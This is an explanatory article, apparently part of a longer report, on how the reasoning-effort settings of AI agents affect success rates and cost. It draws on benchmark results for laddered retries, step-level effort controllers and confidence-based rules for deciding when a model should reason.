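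Showing that losses are rare takes fewer tasks. If reasoning reversed 1% of earlier successes, the chance of seeing no losses among 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who reruns 300 independent successes with reasoning on and sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss share is below about 1%. One failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This limit includes losses from chance, so an agent with noisy results will rarely meet it. If 5% of successes fail on an ordinary rerun, about 15 of the 300 will fail whether or not the agent reasons. For such an agent, it's better to start with tasks it passed on every one of several attempts. The limit is also an average across the types of task in the sample. If the 300 successes are split evenly among ten types, a result with no losses only limits the loss rate within any one type to about 10%.

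### Fixed effort and effort chosen by the model

The simplest way to avoid lost tasks is to leave reasoning off or low, but this also gives up the tasks that reasoning gains. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, found that raising effort from low to the highest level increased the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Losses would have to be very serious to outweigh gains of that size. Still, low effort can be enough for a strong model. In the same benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort used an average of only six reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time, about as often as Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, which used 41,299.

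Sun and colleagues gave models each task's description and asked them to choose the lowest reasoning effort that would still solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. All 12,026 choices cost only about $44, so the problem was their quality. A task description may not contain the information needed to choose well, since a one-line bug report can lead to a one-line fix or a day of searching.

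*Ares* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer version of this idea, in which a separate model chooses the reasoning effort for each step of an agent's work. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and the tasks were customer-service requests to a shop, from the Retail part of TAU-Bench. With GPT-5 choosing, the agent completed 40.0% of tasks, compared with 43.5% for random choice and 54.8% for high effort at every step. Random choice used almost three times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5's choices, so GPT-5's lower score was partly due to choosing too little reasoning. With Gemini 3 Pro choosing, the agent completed 46.1% of tasks, slightly more than with random choice, using about a third as many tokens.

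### Retrying after a verified failure

A more successful policy raises the reasoning level only after a failed attempt. The agent first attempts the task at the lowest level with reasoning on, and an external check tests the result. If the result fails, the agent starts over at the highest level. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0%, the rate for always using the highest level tested, to 88.6%, and cut the cost by 17.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 76.1% to 83.0%, and Kimi K3 from 73.0% to 84.3%.

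Laddering has higher success rates because it keeps every task that the low-effort run solved and adds those that only the high-effort run solved. Always using high effort misses the lost tasks, which only the low-effort run solved. Laddering's advantage is therefore exactly the number of lost tasks, which was 5 out of 88 for GPT-5.6-sol. Sun and colleagues report that laddering matched or beat fixed high effort for every model and benchmark, but it could not have done worse because they calculated its results from runs they had already recorded.

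Some of those five tasks were presumably lost by chance, and a second attempt at any effort level would recover many of these. Laddering also gets two attempts at a task where fixed high effort gets one. To separate the benefit of retrying from that of changing the level, Sun and colleagues used the four runs per level on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. With up to two attempts, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of tasks if both were at low effort, 76.8% if the retry was at xhigh, and 79.9% if both were at xhigh. Retrying at higher effort therefore helped, but starting low didn't improve the success rate over starting high. It was cheaper, at $3.80 per task instead of $6.04.

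Whether that saving is worth a few failures depends on the model. The last column below divides the extra cost of two high-effort attempts by the number of extra tasks they solve.

| Model on DeepSWE | Cost per task, low then high | Cost per task, high then high | Extra tasks solved per 100 | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | $0.31 | $0.43 | 13.5 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | $1.69 | $2.38 | 7.4 | $9 |
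| GPT-5.6-sol | $3.80 | $6.04 | 3.1 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10.99 | $17.61 | 5.2 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | $5.50 | $6.14 | 4.0 | $16 |

("High" means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, which went from high to max.)

For GPT-5.6-luna, starting at low reasoning effort saves about 12 cents a task but solves 13.5 fewer tasks per 100, a bad trade for almost any real software task. For Claude Sonnet 5, starting low makes sense unless a solved task is worth more than about $127.

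Laddering doesn't always save money compared with a single high-effort attempt either. It adds a low-effort run to every task and avoids a high-effort run only where the first attempt succeeds. If all tasks cost the same and low effort solves 60% of them, a low-effort run must cost less than 60% of a high-effort run for the policy to break even. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised the bill for four of the eight models:

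| Model on Terminal-Bench | Change in API cost | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The last column adds the cost of the time a user spends waiting for the model to write, at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. This estimate assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, so it probably overstates the value of speed for agents that work in the background.

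Laddering also depends on a reliable check that is independent of the agent. The benchmark used the official scoring program, which is as good as a check can be. Suppose low effort solves 70 of 100 tasks, and a weaker check accepts 20% of wrong results and rejects 10% of right ones. It then passes 6 of the 30 failures, which the agent never retries. It also discards 7 correct results, and some of the retries may fail, so laddering can lose tasks that low effort had solved. The agent's own judgment is a weak substitute because the agent may check its work against the wrong standard, as GPT-5.6-sol did on the dna-insert task.

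The first attempt must also be possible to undo. Benchmark software gives each attempt a fresh copy of the environment, but a deployed agent that has refunded a customer or sent an email can't start again. In some cases, an operator can let the agent work on a copy, or can hold back payments and messages until the result passes the check. Where neither is possible, a single attempt with a well-tested fixed setting is safer.

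### When turning reasoning off costs more

Higher reasoning effort usually raises the cost of tasks that the model could solve anyway. On Terminal-Bench tasks solved at every level, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase that Sun and colleagues found on any benchmark was 42-fold. For agents, however, turning reasoning off entirely is often not the cheapest setting.

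On tasks that it solved at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. An agent typically resends its whole history to the model at each step, and the provider charges for it each time. A few hundred tokens of planning can therefore lower the total cost if they save several steps.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found a similar pattern with Kimi K3 on four agent benchmarks. On two of them, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its answers and tool commands with reasoning off as at low effort. (Sun and colleagues list no off mode for this model, so it isn't clear how complete the switch was.) Their comparison of neighbouring levels also shows where extra reasoning stopped paying:

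| Step | Change in tokens | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Off to low | −1.48 million | slightly higher |
| Low to high | +0.99 million | from 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to max | +0.80 million | no measurable change |

When reasoning effort was raised from high to max, 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same and 12% to tasks that the model failed at high effort and solved at max. That leaves about 7% for tasks that it solved at high effort and failed at max.

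Failed attempts also use tokens and money, so the useful figure is the total used across all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search through unfamiliar tools, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort in one condition, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Low effort used the most because the count includes tokens from failed attempts. On CoworkerBench, the agent's cost per passing run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for GPT-6 Astra at max, a far wider range than effort settings usually produce within one model.

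### Reasoning at some steps only

Laddering applies one effort level to a whole attempt. But an agent may need to reason at length when it plans a job and barely at all when it opens the next file. Several groups have trained models to distinguish between such steps.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to choose how much reasoning effort an agent uses at each step. They took short successful runs at high effort, had the agent repeat each step three times at every level, and trained the small model to predict the lowest level that reproduced the original action. With the small model choosing the effort, the agent completed 54.8% of the TAU-Bench shop tasks, the same as with high effort throughout, and used 35% fewer reasoning tokens. After the small model was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completed tasks and low effort, the agent completed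 58.5% with 53% fewer tokens.

The results on the airline tasks are less impressive. The fully trained system and medium effort at every step both completed 42.0%, but the trained system used 133,000 reasoning tokens and medium effort used 98,000. An operator who tried all three fixed settings would have found that medium effort did as well with fewer tokens. High effort completed 38.0%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of overthinking, but the token totals imply that there were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference is two tasks.

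Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, trained the agent itself to skip reasoning at some steps. Their method, RACE, rests on the observation that a plan written at one step can guide the next several steps. It works as follows:

1. Take a successful run in which the agent reasoned before every action.
2. Starting from the second step, delete that step's reasoning and calculate how likely the model still is to choose the recorded action at this step and at every later one.
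3. If none of these likelihoods falls by more than a set amount, leave the reasoning out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue to the end of the run, and train the agent on the shortened version.

The method then continues during reinforcement learning. It finds unnecessary reasoning in the agent's new successful runs and trains the agent to end its reasoning immediately in such places. The table compares the resulting agent with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, after standard training.

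| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, RACE | Reduction in reasoning tokens | Steps without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32% | 70% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80% | 56% |
| AppWorld (use of simulated apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSearch (answering questions by search) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62% | 6% |

The savings are large and the average success rates hardly change. On WebShop, though, these averages are consistent with RACE failing anywhere from none to 90% of the tasks that the standard agent completed. The two agents were also trained differently, so an operator who adopts a model like this should treat it as a new model and run the paired test again.

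Trimming an agent's reasoning can also make it fail tasks it would otherwise complete. Zeng and colleagues had a second model delete repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning before each action. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and success stayed at about 89%. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. In another MCP-Atlas experiment, they trimmed only after the first step, deleting text that a judge model had marked as waste, typically about 111 tokens. Nine solved tasks became failures and no failures became successes (p = 0.004), so at least some of the deleted text was evidently useful.

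### Predicting which tasks reasoning will spoil

An operator who could predict which tasks the agent would fail with reasoning could switch reasoning off for just those. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested a simple rule for single questions. The model first answers directly, then reasons only if its confidence in that answer is low. They measured confidence in four ways, including by taking the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens and by asking the model whether its answer was true.

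In realistic conditions, the rule cut reasoning by 25% to 30% while keeping accuracy about the same. But the best measure for one model was often bad for another. The true-or-false question worked best for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than random choice for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat random choice.

They also calculated the result for a perfect rule, under which the model reasons only when its direct answer is wrong. Like laddering, this rule keeps every correct direct answer, so it beats always reasoning by the share of questions the model gets right directly but wrong with reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, that share was about 5%, including any questions lost by chance, and none of the four confidence measures came close to recovering all of them.

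Sheng and Lu tried to predict directly which correct answers a model would lose after an update. They studied models with reasoning off, so their results apply to reasoning modes only by analogy. Their signals included the new version's confidence and several measures of how far its predictions had moved from the old version's. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a random question with a lost answer as riskier than a random question without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

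On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly, but in a live system nobody knows which questions those are. Among all questions, it scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence marks hard questions in general, including many that both versions get wrong. Other signals held up better on programming tasks, but none worked best everywhere.

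Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three cases, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three more correct answers. In the other two, it recovered some answers that only the old version got right but lost about as many that only the new version got right. They picked the signal for each case after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.
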